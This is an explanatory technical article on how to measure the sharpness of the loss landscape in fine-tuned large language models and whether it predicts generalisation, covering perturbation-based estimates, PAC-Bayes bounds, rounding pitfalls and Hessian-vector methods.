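# Measuring sharpness in fine-tuned large models and testing whether it predicts downstream generalisation

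## What sharpness is and why it might predict generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. If the loss hardly rises, the solution is called flat. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that flat solutions do better than sharp ones on new examples. They developed the idea on small networks trained from scratch, and it is much less clear that it holds for large models trained first on broad data and then adapted to a task.

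### The loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights alone, with the data held fixed. With a single weight it is a curve, and near the bottom of a valley the loss rises by approximately ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature, or second derivative, at that point. A step of 0.1 from there raises the loss by about 0.005 if λ is 1 and by about 0.5 if λ is 100.

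With two weights the landscape is a surface, and its curvature depends on the direction of travel. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, holds this information. For a small change δ to the weights w,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the slope, which is zero at an exact minimum. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. Researchers usually boil them down to one number, either the largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) or the trace (the sum of them all). These can disagree. Suppose one model has curvatures of 100 and 1 and another has 60 and 60. The largest eigenvalue makes the first model sharper, 100 against 60, while the trace makes the second sharper, 120 against 101.

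In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) relate the trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian to how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. For small perturbations, the mean rise under random noise depends on the trace. The largest rise within a fixed distance depends on the top eigenvalue, but only at a minimum, because elsewhere the slope has a much larger effect than the curvature. This condition matters in practice because people often stop training large models well before the training error reaches zero.

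### Fine-tuning, and what "generalisation" refers to

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general dataset, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to fine-tune fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. A LoRA model therefore has two loss landscapes, one over the few new numbers and one over all the weights. *5% > 100%* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning multimodal models, draws on earlier work on a method called Flat-LoRA to point out that flatness in the first landscape does not guarantee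 flatness in the second.

Studies of sharpness use the word "generalisation" for three different outcomes. Test error is the error on held-out examples of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, or the same difference in loss. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is the error on data that differ systematically from the fine-tuning data, for instance sketches where the model trained on photographs. With invented numbers:

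| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1% | 8% |
| Test error | 10% | 12% |
| Generalisation gap | 9 points | 4 points |
| OOD error | 35% | 28% |

Model A has lower test error, but model B does better on the other two measures. If B is also flatter, comparing the two models gives evidence that flatter models generalise better when generalisation is measured by the gap, but evidence against this when it is measured by test error.

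The generalisation gap and the test error move nearly together when every model reaches the same training loss. To ensure this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained each network until its loss reached a set threshold. Pools of fine-tuned models seldom have matching training losses. OOD error can also vary widely among models with similar test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a pool of 100 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies had very similar test accuracy, but their accuracy on one type of OOD example ranged from 5% to 55%.

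### Why flatness might help

The most common argument treats the test loss as the training loss surface moved slightly to one side, because the two losses come from different examples. The trained weights then no longer sit at the lowest point, and the loss there rises by ½λ times the square of the shift, where λ is the curvature. The same shift therefore raises the loss a hundred times as much in a valley with curvature 100 as in one with curvature 1. The same reasoning applies to OOD data, where the shift would probably be larger. The argument relies on three assumptions that don't follow from the definition of sharpness: the surface keeps its shape as it moves, the shift is about as large for sharp models as for flat ones, and the shift has some component along the steep directions.

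An older argument links flatness to how precisely a trained network's weights must be stated. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper followed by a longer journal article in 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed a tolerable training error and drew the largest box around the solution, with one side per weight, inside which the error stays tolerable. If a weight can move by Δ either way, stating it takes about −log₂ Δ bits, so a weight that must be right to within 0.001 needs about 10 bits, and one with a leeway of 0.25 needs 2. A flat solution has a large box and therefore a short description. The principle of minimum description length favours the model that takes the fewest bits to state, so it predicts that a flat solution will overfit less.

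The derivation makes two explicit assumptions. The first is that minima of the training error lie close to weights that are probable given the true relation between inputs and outputs. The second is that modelling this relation does not require every weight to be exact.

Modern interest in sharpness comes mostly from an experiment on batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. Large batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six small networks on image and speech data, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was high either way, but test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six networks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage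 points. They then searched a small box around each solution for the largest rise in loss. By this measure, the large-batch solutions were between 9 and more than 200 times sharper. Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch steps knocks the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one. They also found that the sharp solutions were steep in only about 5% of directions and fairly flat in the rest.

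This correlation comes from varying only the batch size, which may have changed sharpness and accuracy separately. Some of Keskar and colleagues' own results suggest this. When they enlarged the training set with rotated, shifted and mirrored images, one large-batch network reached 90.3% test accuracy, about the same as its small-batch counterpart's 89.8%, yet its solution was still very sharp. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered a different explanation, that large-batch runs do worse because they make fewer weight updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can close the gap entirely. Large-batch solutions also lie closer to the starting weights, by a factor of 3 to 10 in Keskar's runs, so the distance travelled from those weights is another possible explanation.

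### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") turns the information argument into a theorem. Before looking at the training data, choose a probability distribution over weights, the prior. After training, add random noise to the trained weights, so that they too become a distribution. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the guarantee in a form that isolates sharpness. With m training examples and 95% probability,

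expected loss of the noisy network on new data ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(KL + ln 40m) / m].

Expected sharpness is the mean rise in training loss when noise is added to the weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the information needed to get from the prior to the noisy weights. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then KL = d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre of the prior to the trained weights. More noise makes the KL term smaller and the sharpness term larger. A flat solution can keep both terms small because it can take a lot of noise before its loss rises.

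With 50,000 examples and a distance d of 1, a flat solution that keeps its low loss under noise of σ = 0.1 has a KL of 50, and the last term is about 0.14. A sharp solution that keeps its low loss only up to σ = 0.01 has a KL of 5,000, and the term is about 1.27, so the bound guarantees nothing about a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning suits this theory well because the pre-trained weights are a natural centre for the prior. They exist before the fine-tuning data is used, and the trained weights usually stay near them. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) built a bound on this basis in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*. The bound depends mainly on vᵀHv for each layer, where v is the change in the layer's weights during fine-tuning and H is the layer's Hessian with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. This quantity is large when fine-tuning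 has moved the weights far in directions of high curvature. It correlated with the observed generalisation gap across seven ways of fine-tuning, including early stopping and an explicit limit on distance from the pre-trained weights. However, seven methods is a small sample, and the quantity combines distance with curvature, so the correlation is not evidence for sharpness alone.

### Why a bound does not rank models

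An upper bound that increases with sharpness does not show that the flatter of two models will generalise better, because the model with the lower bound can still generalise worse. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives such a bound, but its conclusion that "flatter minima generalize better" does not follow from it.

The looser the bound, the further the actual error can lie below it. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) tuned the noise to make the bound as tight as they could for networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes. They obtained upper bounds of 16% to 22% on the test error, which was around 3% when measured on held-out data. This was an achievement, as earlier bounds for networks of that size had guaranteed nothing, but we can infer very little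 about two networks' actual errors from a difference of a point or two between such bounds. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, as a precedent. It too appears in generalisation bounds as something to keep small, but in practice a larger VC dimension typically goes with better generalisation.

Sharpness is also only one term of the sum. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on random ones, which a network can memorise but which don't help it classify new images. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp, so sharpness alone ranked the useless models first. As Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, rescaling the weights can also change sharpness without changing what the network computes. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness has to be considered together with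 the size of the weights. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen such pairings and found that well-chosen ones account for the generalisation gap in a broad range of settings, though some cases remained unexplained.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use the bound more carefully in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. They construct by hand a transformer that computes a given Boolean function, and work out its sharpness and the size of its weights. They then explicitly assume that training finds a solution that is no sharper and has no larger weights, and obtain a guarantee for that solution. The guarantee concerns which functions a transformer can learn from a given amount of data, and was not meant for picking the better of two trained models.

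Whether sharpness ranks real models by how well they generalise is therefore an empirical question, and early results were mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small image networks and compared over 40 candidate measures, of which those based on sharpness predicted generalisation best overall. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from theirs and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation in at least one experimental setting.

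### Two hypotheses, and two uses of sharpness

Andriushchenko and colleagues separate two claims that are usually made together. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation across a set of models, which would at least suggest a causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well, though sharper models may too. Suppose the five flattest of fifty fine-tuned models all have low test error, while test error among the other forty-five is unrelated to sharpness. The strong hypothesis would be false, but the weak one would still hold, and someone who only wants a safe choice could pick the flattest model. Andriushchenko and colleagues found support for neither hypothesis in the settings they examined.

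In both hypotheses, sharpness is a predictor, measured after training to compare finished models. One can also use it as a regulariser, reducing it during training in the hope of a better model. Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights, which often improves test performance. Yet the size of the weights does not reliably predict which of many finished networks will generalise, since in many architectures one can enlarge the weights in one layer and shrink those in the next without changing any output.

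Evidence that penalising sharpness improves generalisation is easily mistaken for evidence that sharpness predicts it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared ordinary training with their flatness-seeking method ten times on a small noisy classification task. Ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, and their method ended at most 0.25 above it. This result supports using sharpness as a regulariser, as do the reported gains from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the method's best-known modern descendant. But a penalty can help through some side effect on training. It can also fail even when the measure does predict generalisation. Jiang and colleagues note that the penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, or that ordinary training may already keep the quantity low.

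*TuneAhead* (2026), a system for forecasting how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning, depends on the claim that sharpness predicts generalisation. It runs a short trial of the training, adds Gaussian noise to the resulting weights several times, and uses the mean rise in loss as one of its signals. This signal is useful only if flatter trial runs tend to precede better models, which success with SAM would not establish.

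## Estimating sharpness by perturbing the weights

The most direct way to measure sharpness is to change the weights a little and see how much the loss rises. This works for any model one can run, however large. The result depends on the size of the change (the radius, ρ) and on whether one takes the mean rise over random changes or the largest rise that any change within that radius can cause.

### Average-case sharpness

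Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss when random noise moves every weight:

S_avg(ρ) = E[L(w + δ) − L(w)],

where the entries of δ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ. To estimate it:

1. Fix a set of examples and compute the loss of the unchanged model on them.
2. Save a copy of the weights, then add fresh noise to every weight.
3. Compute the loss on the same examples and subtract the first loss.
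4. Restore the weights from the saved copy. (Subtracting the noise instead leaves small rounding errors, which build up.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the differences.

In *TuneAhead*, this estimate took around a minute per dataset for fine-tuning datasets of 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

The expansion L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ shows what the measure captures when ρ is small. The term g·δ averages to zero, because each entry of δ is as likely to be negative as positive. In δᵀHδ, products of two different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages ρ². Only the diagonal of H is left, so

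S_avg(ρ) ≈ (ρ²/2) · trace(H).

The slope g has dropped out, so this holds anywhere in the landscape and not just at a minimum.

### Worst-case sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a set distance of the weights:

S_max(ρ) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with length at most ρ.

At a minimum the slope is zero and only ½ δᵀHδ remains. Split δ into components along the principal directions of H. Each component adds half its squared length times the curvature in its direction, and the squared lengths can sum to at most ρ². The rise is largest when the whole of δ points in the steepest direction, which gives

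S_max(ρ) ≈ (ρ²/2) · λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H.

The loss ½(100a² + b²) has its minimum at a = b = 0, with curvatures of 100 and 1. With ρ = 0.1, the average-case sharpness is ½(100 × 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.505. The worst-case sharpness is ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.

### Why the two radii are not comparable

The average of 0.505 can exceed the maximum of 0.5 because ρ means something different in each formula. In the worst-case formula, ρ limits the length of the whole change. In the average-case formula, it is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, so the whole change has a length of about ρ√d for a model with d weights. In the example this is 0.14, which is longer than the 0.1 allowed in the worst case. Random changes with a length of exactly 0.1 raise the loss by 0.2525 on average, about half the maximum.

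In a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so noise with ρ = 0.001 moves the weights a total distance of about 84. A worst-case change with ρ = 0.001 moves them at most 0.001. A change of length 84 in the most damaging direction would probably ruin the model, so matching the distances would not help much, and each measure needs its own range of radii.

Some studies use a third convention and limit each weight's change separately. The allowed changes then form a box whose corners lie ρ√d from the centre. Andriushchenko and colleagues used boxes for their fine-tuned BERT models, with each side scaled to the size of the corresponding weight. Their worst-case radii ran from 0.0005 to 0.002, while their radii for random changes were 200 times as large, from 0.1 to 0.4. A radius therefore means little unless the paper also states the type of perturbation.

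### Searching for the worst case

Estimating worst-case sharpness requires a search, because nobody can try every δ. Projected gradient ascent starts from a random point within the allowed distance and steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step ends beyond that distance, the method moves back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this for a set number of steps and keeps the highest loss it finds.

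Every point on this path is allowed, so apart from rounding error the estimate can't be too high, but it can easily be too low. If the search in the example above starts at a = 0.001 with a step size of 0.001, each step multiplies a by 1.1. After 20 steps, a is only 0.0067 and the estimated sharpness is 0.002 instead of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the search reaches the edge in two steps.

The error also differs between models. If the steep curvature is 25 instead of 100, the true sharpness is a quarter as large, but the estimate from the search with the small step size is 67 times smaller. A badly tuned search can therefore distort a comparison even when every model gets the same settings.

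SAM, the training method that seeks flat solutions, uses a single step. *Bi-LoRA* (2025), a method for using SAM when fine-tuning large models, gives this step as δ = ρg/‖g‖, the full distance along the gradient. The step takes little enough compute to repeat at every training update, but it can measure sharpness very poorly near a minimum. At the point a = 0, b = 0.01 in the example, the gradient points entirely along b, so the single step gives a rise of 0.006, while the true maximum is still 0.5. More steps from the same point would not help, because the gradient along a stays at zero. Starting from a random point avoids this problem.

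Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD in 2020 to find small changes to an input that make a classifier mislabel it, without the need to tune the step size. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted it to search over weights. The algorithm combines each new gradient step with some of the previous movement and records the best point so far. At set checkpoints, it tests whether the search is still making progress. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point.

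They found that 20 steps were enough on ResNet-18, a small image network, because running 50, 100 or 200 made no visible difference to the sharpness values. Anyone measuring a large language model should therefore repeat the check on a few models.

### Models that are not at a minimum

The formula with λ_max holds only at a minimum, and fine-tuning often stops before reaching one. The most damaging small change is then a step along the gradient, which raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on adapting language models while they are in use, proves that the true maximum increase differs from ρ‖g‖ by at most βρ²/2, where β bounds how fast the gradient changes nearby.

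The gradient term grows with ρ and the curvature term with ρ², so the gradient dominates at small radii. With a gradient of length 1 and a largest curvature of 100, the gradient term contributes 0.001 at ρ = 0.001, and the curvature term at most 0.00005. The two are equal at ρ = 2‖g‖/λ_max, which is 0.02 here. Below that radius, worst-case sharpness mostly measures gradient length, and a model may rank as sharp only because its training stopped early. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran one set of experiments using only models with a training error of at most 1%.

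Cheng and colleagues remove the slope differently, by perturbing the weights in both directions and computing L(w + δ) + L(w − δ) − 2L(w). The slope's effects on the two perturbed losses are equal and opposite, so they cancel and leave δᵀHδ. They then search for the direction that makes this quantity largest.

Using opposite pairs also makes average-case estimates much less noisy, because the slope affects every individual draw but not the mean. Suppose the curvatures are again 100 and 1, the gradient has length 1 and ρ is 0.001. The mean rise is about 0.00005, while the slope makes single draws vary by about 0.001, or 20 times the mean rise. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean would take around 40,000 single draws, but only about 200 opposite pairs.

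### m-sharpness

One can search for a single worst-case change to the weights for the whole dataset, or split the data into batches of m examples, search separately for each batch and average the results. This average is called m-sharpness. When the whole dataset is split into equal batches, m-sharpness is at least as large as the sharpness from the single search, because each batch gets its own worst-case change.

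Suppose that increasing a weight raises the loss on one example and lowers it by the same amount on another. If both examples are in one batch, a small change to this weight doesn't change the mean loss. With m = 1, the search moves the weight up for the first example and down for the second, and the loss rises both times. So m-sharpness can be large even where the loss on the full dataset has no slope, and the gradient is likely to matter more with small batches. For average-case sharpness, the batch size doesn't change the expected result, because the mean of equal-sized batch means is the overall mean.

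Foret and colleagues, who introduced SAM, suggested that sharpness can predict generalisation better when m is small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried m = 16, 32, 64 and 128 on small image models and found that the choice changed the sharpness values only slightly and did not change the overall trend. They used m = 256 for their larger models. Worst-case sharpness values from studies with very different m are still not directly comparable.

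### Choosing the radius

As ρ shrinks, both measures reduce to the slope and curvature at a single point, and Hessian methods can then estimate the trace or the largest eigenvalue directly. At a finite radius, the measures also depend on the loss further from that point, which can reverse the ranking of two minima by sharpness. For example, one minimum might be a narrow groove with curvature 100 that levels off at a distance of 0.01, and the other a wide bowl with curvature 10. At a radius of 0.01, the loss has risen by 0.005 in the groove and 0.0005 in the bowl. At a radius of 0.1, the rise is still 0.005 in the groove but 0.05 in the bowl.

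The right radius can't be determined from theory alone. If flatness helps because the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss, the relevant radius is the size of the shift, which nobody knows. Cheng and colleagues found that the radius mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue, and that larger radii often explained generalisation better. Their largest noise had a standard deviation of half each weight's size, and they used it on networks much smaller than today's language models.

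It makes sense to measure sharpness at several radii. To check whether the smallest radii are in the range where the approximation holds, one can divide the average-case result by ρ², which should give the same value at each of them. A radius is too large if it reduces every model to guessing, because the results then hardly depend on which model was perturbed.

### Measuring a fine-tuned language model

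Published measurements differ a good deal in their details. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in language models with up to 8 billion weights at successive points in pre-training. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the noise changed the model's predictions, instead of measuring how much it raised the loss.

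| | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues | *TuneAhead* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rise in loss | Change in predictions | Rise in loss |
| Data | 2,048 training examples in 8 batches | About 4,000 texts from the Pile, a public text collection | The fine-tuning dataset |
| Random noise | Scaled to each weight's size | Standard deviation of 0.00001 for every weight | Same standard deviation for every weight, value not given |
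| Draws | 100 per batch | 10 per batch | Number not given |

The divergence has an advantage for models that are still far from a minimum: its slope is zero at the unperturbed weights, because it is zero without noise and never negative. It also doesn't require correct answers. But it treats a change in predictions as equally bad whether the new predictions are better or worse, so it is a proxy for sharpness as defined here. Rofin and colleagues found that it closely tracked the true largest eigenvalue through pre-training in a model with 14 million weights, which is encouraging but covers only one very small model.

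Sharpness should be measured on training examples, because the argument for flatness concerns the training loss, and every model in a comparison should get the same examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out data augmentation (the random alterations that some training runs make to images). When they put it back in for their small image models, the trend hardly changed at small radii but changed more at large ones.

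Instruction fine-tuning often computes the loss only on response tokens. If the sharpness measurement also counts prompt tokens, it uses a different loss from the one training minimised, probably one with a steeper slope at the fine-tuned weights. The result also depends on how the loss is averaged. Suppose noise raises the loss by 0.5 per token on a 10-token answer and by 0.01 per token on a 990-token answer. The mean increase is 0.015 over tokens but 0.255 over answers. The best default is to use the same loss as in training.

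One can measure the sharpness of a LoRA model by perturbing either the small added matrices alone or all the weights. In the earlier example of a rank-8 addition, the full matrix has 256 times as many numbers as the added matrices, so the same noise per number produces a change 16 times as long. Measuring sharpness over all the weights involves merging the addition into the original weights, then perturbing the result. A comparison between LoRA models and fully fine-tuned ones needs this step, because only the full weights exist in both.

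Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. It has to be disabled during the measurement, or the loss will vary from one run to the next even if the weights haven't changed.

**Baseline loss.** Sharpness is hard to compare between models with different training losses. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, divides worst-case sharpness by 1 plus the loss and multiplies by 100. A rise in loss of 0.1 gives 8.3 if the loss was 0.2, and 3.3 if it was 2. This correction makes a badly fitted model look flatter, so the uncorrected rise and the loss are also worth reporting.

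**Draws and error bars.** The standard error of the mean rise in loss is the standard deviation of the individual rises divided by the square root of the number of draws. The number of draws needed depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. If a single direction holds nearly all of it, the standard deviation is about 140% of the mean, and 100 draws leave an error of 14%. If 1,000 directions share it equally, the standard deviation is 4.5% of the mean, and 10 draws are plenty. These figures assume a small radius and opposite pairs of perturbations, so that the slope has no effect.

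Using the same noise for every model makes comparisons more precise, because the models then share much of the random error. The choice of examples adds further uncertainty, which can be estimated from the spread between batches. For worst-case sharpness, running the search from several random starts shows how much the result varies, but every run may still underestimate the maximum.

### Rounding

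Large language models often store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is too coarse for these measurements. It has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, spaced about 0.0078 apart. The spacing halves each time the numbers halve, so small weights have the same relative precision as large ones.

If we increase a bfloat16 weight of 1.5 by 0.2%, to 1.503, the computer rounds it back to 1.5 because the next available value is 1.5078. Of the 128 bfloat16 values from 1 to just below 2, only the five highest change under a 0.2% increase, and they jump by about 0.4%. In their main ImageNet measurements, Andriushchenko and colleagues let each weight move by at most 0.2%. Rounding to bfloat16 would erase almost all of such a perturbation, so nearly any model would seem flat.

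Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2% works somewhat better, because some draws are large enough to survive rounding, but roughly four in five weights would stay unchanged and the rest would move by a full rounding step. Finer noise is almost entirely lost. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so with the standard deviation of 0.00001 that Rofin and colleagues used, only a draw beyond six standard deviations would change the weight.

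The remedy is to copy the weights into float32, a 32-bit format with over 8 million values between 1 and 2, and add the noise there. For 7 billion weights, the copy takes 28 gigabytes, compared with 14 in bfloat16. The model must also run in float32, since the common "mixed precision" setting converts the weights back to bfloat16 before using them. The loss must be computed in float32 too, because bfloat16 values near 2 are 0.016 apart, which is more than many of the rises in loss one wants to measure.

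Two quick tests catch most of these mistakes. With ρ = 0, the measured rise should be exactly zero. Doubling a small ρ should roughly quadruple the average-case rise. If the rise drops abruptly to zero below some radius, the likely cause is rounding.

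## Estimating curvature in models with billions of parameters

At a small enough radius, sharpness depends only on the gradient and the Hessian at a single point. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill nearly 200 million terabytes in float32, so nobody builds it. The standard methods need only the product of the Hessian and a chosen direction v, and this product is a list of 7 billion numbers, the same size as the model.

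### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for training, can also compute this product:

1. Compute the gradient g and keep the record of the operations that produced it.
2. Multiply g by v entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the single number g·v.
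3. Differentiate this number with respect to the weights, holding v fixed. The result is Hv.

For the loss ½(100a² + b²), the gradient g is (100a, b). With v = (0.6, 0.8), g·v is 60a + 0.8b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are 60 and 0.8, so Hv = (60, 0.8), where H is the Hessian. The curvature along v is vᵀHv = 0.6 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 36.64. Pearlmutter published this method of computing Hv in 1994, and it takes about as much compute as two backward passes.

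Two features of the software for large models cause problems. The first is Flash Attention, a fast implementation of attention that avoids storing the full table of scores between tokens. It computes the gradient with purpose-built code. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that such code typically has no second derivative, so step 3 fails. Switching to ordinary attention solves this but uses more memory.

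The other obstacle is sharding. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a common way to train a model too large for one GPU, splits the weights across GPUs. It combines the gradients outside the operations that automatic differentiation records, so they can't be differentiated a second time.

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) avoided both problems by switching Flash Attention off and placing whole layers on different GPUs, which keeps the record of the computation intact. It could then analyse a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight GPUs. The method is slow because the layers run in sequence, so only one GPU works at a time. Granziol allots 24 GPU-hours to each Hessian-vector product.

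### Finite differences and the choice of step

One can also compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε.

Approximating the Hessian-vector product Hv by finite differences takes two ordinary gradient passes and no second derivatives, so it works with Flash Attention and FSDP. The result is the average of Hv over the short segment between the two points where the gradients are computed, which smooths out ripples in the loss narrower than the step.

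Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, built their software on this formula. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs, their software computed a product in 22 seconds, while HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch 40% as large. Adding a second machine with eight more GPUs made the products 1.8 times faster. These times are for a single batch, and a product averaged over a whole dataset takes proportionally longer.

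The step ε must be neither too large nor too small. If it is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and this error grows with ε². If it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which grows as 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev balance the two for a direction v of length 1:

| | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rounding error | 0.00000012 | 0.0039 |
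| Best step ε | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 0.1 |
| Typical error in Hv | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

These are orders of magnitude, and smaller steps worked better in the paper's own tests. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for step sizes ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Anyone using this method should therefore try several step sizes and look for a range where the result is stable.

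The formula behind the table accounts for rounding in the gradients but not in the perturbed weights. A direction of length 1 in a model with 7 billion weights has entries of about 1/84,000. A step of 0.1 moves each weight by about 0.000001, a change that bfloat16 would round away for a weight near 0.02. One therefore has to add the perturbation in float32, as with random noise.

Even float32 may be too coarse for very large models. Granziol and Juarev used ε = 0.0001 on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. If v had length 1, as in their formula, a typical weight should have moved by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but float32 numbers near 0.02 are 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so only much smaller weights would have moved as intended. They call this spectrum only indicative because they don't know the model's training data, and rounding is a second reason for caution.

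### Power iteration for the largest eigenvalue

Multiplying a direction by H scales its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the curvature along that eigenvector. Power iteration starts from a random direction of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The component along the eigenvector with the largest absolute curvature grows fastest and eventually dominates. If y is the current direction, yᵀHy estimates that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

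Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 50 and the starting direction has equal components along both. After five Hessian-vector products, the first component is 32 times the second, and the estimate is 99.95. In a model with 7 billion parameters, however, a random starting direction has a component of only about 1/84,000 along the steepest direction. If the second-largest eigenvalue is half the largest, it can take 16 products for that component to match all the others combined, and if it is 90% of the largest, about 108. In practice most curvatures are close to zero, so their components shrink faster.

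*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for measuring curvature during training and uses it on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The direction of greatest curvature changes slowly, so the search can start from the one found at the previous step. In a four-layer transformer small enough for an exact calculation, this direction usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (6 degrees) per step. Starting from the previous direction gave accurate values after five products, while random starts still had larger errors after 20. A single finished checkpoint has no previous direction, so the search has to start from a random one.

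Power iteration finds the eigenvalue furthest from zero, which may be negative. For the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Wikipedia text, Granziol's estimates ran from about −82,000 to 21,000, so power iteration would have converged to about −82,000. Worst-case sharpness depends on the largest positive eigenvalue. To find it, one can add 82,000v to each product of the Hessian and the current vector v, which raises every eigenvalue by 82,000, then subtract 82,000 from the resulting eigenvalue.

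### Hutchinson's estimator for the trace

The trace of the Hessian H can be estimated by drawing several random vectors z, with entries of +1 or −1, and averaging zᵀHz over them. The off-diagonal entries of H contribute zero on average, so only the diagonal remains, as with the random noise in average-case sharpness.

For a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the trace is 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and (1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The other two choices of sign repeat these values, so the mean is 5. A single draw is off by 2, and the mean of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.2, or 4% of the trace. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, every draw would give exactly 5.

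The opposite pairs of perturbations in the previous section estimate the same quantity from losses alone. They take less compute because they need no gradients, but rounding error in a second difference of losses grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. The Hessian-vector product is the better choice for measuring the curvature at a point instead of the rise in loss at a finite radius.

Positive and negative curvatures cancel in the trace, so a model with curvatures of 100, −40 and −60 has a trace of zero, the same as a perfectly flat one.

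### Lanczos quadrature for the whole spectrum

Power iteration throws away every direction except the latest. The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products by combining the directions it has visited. Starting from a random q₁ of length 1, each step computes

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, with αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ,

where βₖ₊₁ is the number that gives qₖ₊₁ length 1. In exact arithmetic, each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. After m steps, the α and β values form a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate those of H, and the approximation is best at the two ends of the spectrum.

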